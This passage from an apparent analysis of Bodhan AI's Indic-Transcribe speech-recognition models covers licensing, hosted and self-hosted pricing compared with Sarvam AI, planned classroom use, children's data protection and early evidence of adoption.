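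Public funding strengthens the case for looser licence terms. When Sarvam AI received a computing subsidy of ₹98.68 crore (₹987 million) from the government's IndiaAI Mission, critics asked why work that taxpayers had helped pay for should stay closed. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that the company then decided to release its models under permissive licences. The same question applies to Bodhan AI, a centre set up by the Ministry of Education. *Advancing Open-Source AI in India* (2026), a policy brief for Germany's development ministry (BMZ), presents open-source AI as a way to lower barriers for India's startups, researchers and public institutions. Free self-hosting already lowers many of these barriers, but a small company without its own servers would benefit from a choice of hosts.

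Bodhan AI also has an interest in the hosting rule, because it sells a hosted service and can decide which commercial rivals may offer the same model. It lists itself as a nonprofit, and customers who find its service too expensive can run the model themselves, so its power over prices is limited. The rule would be easier to defend if Bodhan AI published the criteria it uses to grant permission.

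### Prices and access

Sankrityayan reported on 10 September 2026 that the hosted service cost ₹0.10 per minute of audio (₹6 an hour), with ₹10 of free credit for new accounts. The price may have changed since. In April, Sarvam AI's *API Pricing* listed its commercial speech-to-text service at ₹30 an hour, five times as much, with an extra charge for identifying speakers.

| Service | 45-minute lesson | 1,000 hours | Free credit covers |
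|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe | ₹4.50 | ₹6,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Sarvam AI | ₹22.50 | ₹30,000 | About 33 hours |
| Sarvam AI with speaker labels | ₹33.75 | ₹45,000 | About 22 hours |

In August, AWS still listed the live version of Saaras V3 at ₹30 an hour. Indic-Transcribe therefore looks like good value for recorded speech, particularly if the hosted service runs Core. Sankrityayan gives a single price for Indic-Transcribe without specifying the version. Sarvam's larger free credit makes it easier to run a proper trial before paying.

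Customers have to do more of the work themselves with Indic-Transcribe. Each request can contain at most 30 seconds of audio, the length of the longest clip in the model's training data, so a 45-minute lesson needs at least 90 requests and 1,000 hours need at least 120,000. Cutting at pauses produces shorter clips and more requests, but it doesn't raise the price because Bodhan AI charges by the minute. Overlapping the clips does raise the price, and with Muesli's 28-second chunks and one-second overlaps, the lesson would cost about ₹4.67. The customer's software also has to resend failed requests and put the transcribed pieces in order. Requests use OpenAI's API format, so developers can adapt existing code.

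Self-hosting could be much cheaper for a large archive. At the speed given in the draft Core card, 911 times real time, one NVIDIA H100 chip would transcribe 1,000 hours of audio in about 66 minutes. Renting the chip at an assumed ₹300 an hour would cost about ₹330, compared with ₹6,000 for the hosted service. Paying an engineer to set it up could easily cost more than the difference, so the hosted service makes sense for small jobs.

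Bodhan AI's code for running the model comes with the weights, and the standard loading command lets that code run on the user's computer. An organisation with strict security rules should review the code and stay on one fixed version, as phequals did for the conversion.

### The plan for schools

According to 葉 (2026), in the Chinese-language news report *輝達助印度推多語言教育 AI 開放模型搶攻主權 AI 基礎建設*, Bodhan AI wants its planned set of shared components, the Bharat EduAI Stack, to stop each Indian state from building its own tools and data formats. Education companies could then spend less on basic models and more on lessons, teacher tools and ease of use. 葉 also suggests that developers could compress the models to run on devices in classrooms with poor internet connections. The Apple conversions show that this is technically possible for Flex, though so far only on fairly expensive computers.

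Bodhan AI announced two applications alongside the models, TutorBot for students and Teacher Assistant Bot for teachers, according to India Education Diary's *Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat Launch Four Open AI Models* (2026). Free Press Journal describes the educational applications as free and mentions state governments among the intended users. It is unclear whether either bot uses Indic-Transcribe yet.

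Accuracy matters more in a tutor than in a searchable archive. If the model gets a key word of a student's question wrong, the tutor may answer a different question, and a young child may not notice. The model may also make more errors with children, because their voices are higher than adults' and young children pronounce some sounds differently. Bodhan AI has published no separate results for children.

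The licence makes each user responsible for following data protection law, including India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which generally requires a parent's consent before an organisation processes a child's data. A school that runs the model locally can keep recordings of children on its own computers, but one that uses the hosted service has to send them to Bodhan AI.

The Week and DT Next report that the service runs on "sovereign digital infrastructure", which presumably means servers under Indian control. This could limit foreign access to the recordings, but it doesn't determine how long Bodhan AI keeps them, who can listen to them or whether they can be used as training data. A school should get written answers to those questions before it uses the service in class.

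### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence of how widely people use Indic-Transcribe. In the first week after the release, Bodhan AI's page on Hugging Face showed 58 downloads of Core and 95 of Flex, while its card for Flex showed 448. These counts are small, but they are early. They also don't measure the number of users, since one developer can download a model several times and one download can serve thousands of people.

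The clearest examples of outside use are the two Apple conversions, both of Flex. Muesli offers its version as an experimental option. sookie90 made the other to test whether Veere could use Flex to re-transcribe recordings in the background, on the device. That conversion had six downloads in the month before its page was copied. Both show that developers could adapt the model quickly, but neither is evidence of regular use by many people.

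sookie90 also tested Flex on 200 clips from a collection called CoSHE, using romanized output. The original model had an error rate of 15.6% when the scoring ignored differences of script, and the Apple version had 13.4%. When the scoring was strict, the Apple version's error rate rose to 43.6%, so most of the counted errors came from how words were written. Flex's published Hindi score of 4.1% isn't directly comparable, but this small test is a reason not to expect 4% on other recordings.

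phequals checked a single 30-second synthetic sample of mixed Hindi and English. The conversion reproduced the original model's transcript exactly, including its mistakes.

There appear to have been no public reports from October to early December 2026 of a school, state government or company using Indic-Transcribe in regular service. Some may be using it privately, since the licence doesn't require them to announce it. The classroom uses described in the launch coverage are best treated as plans until a school or state reports results.
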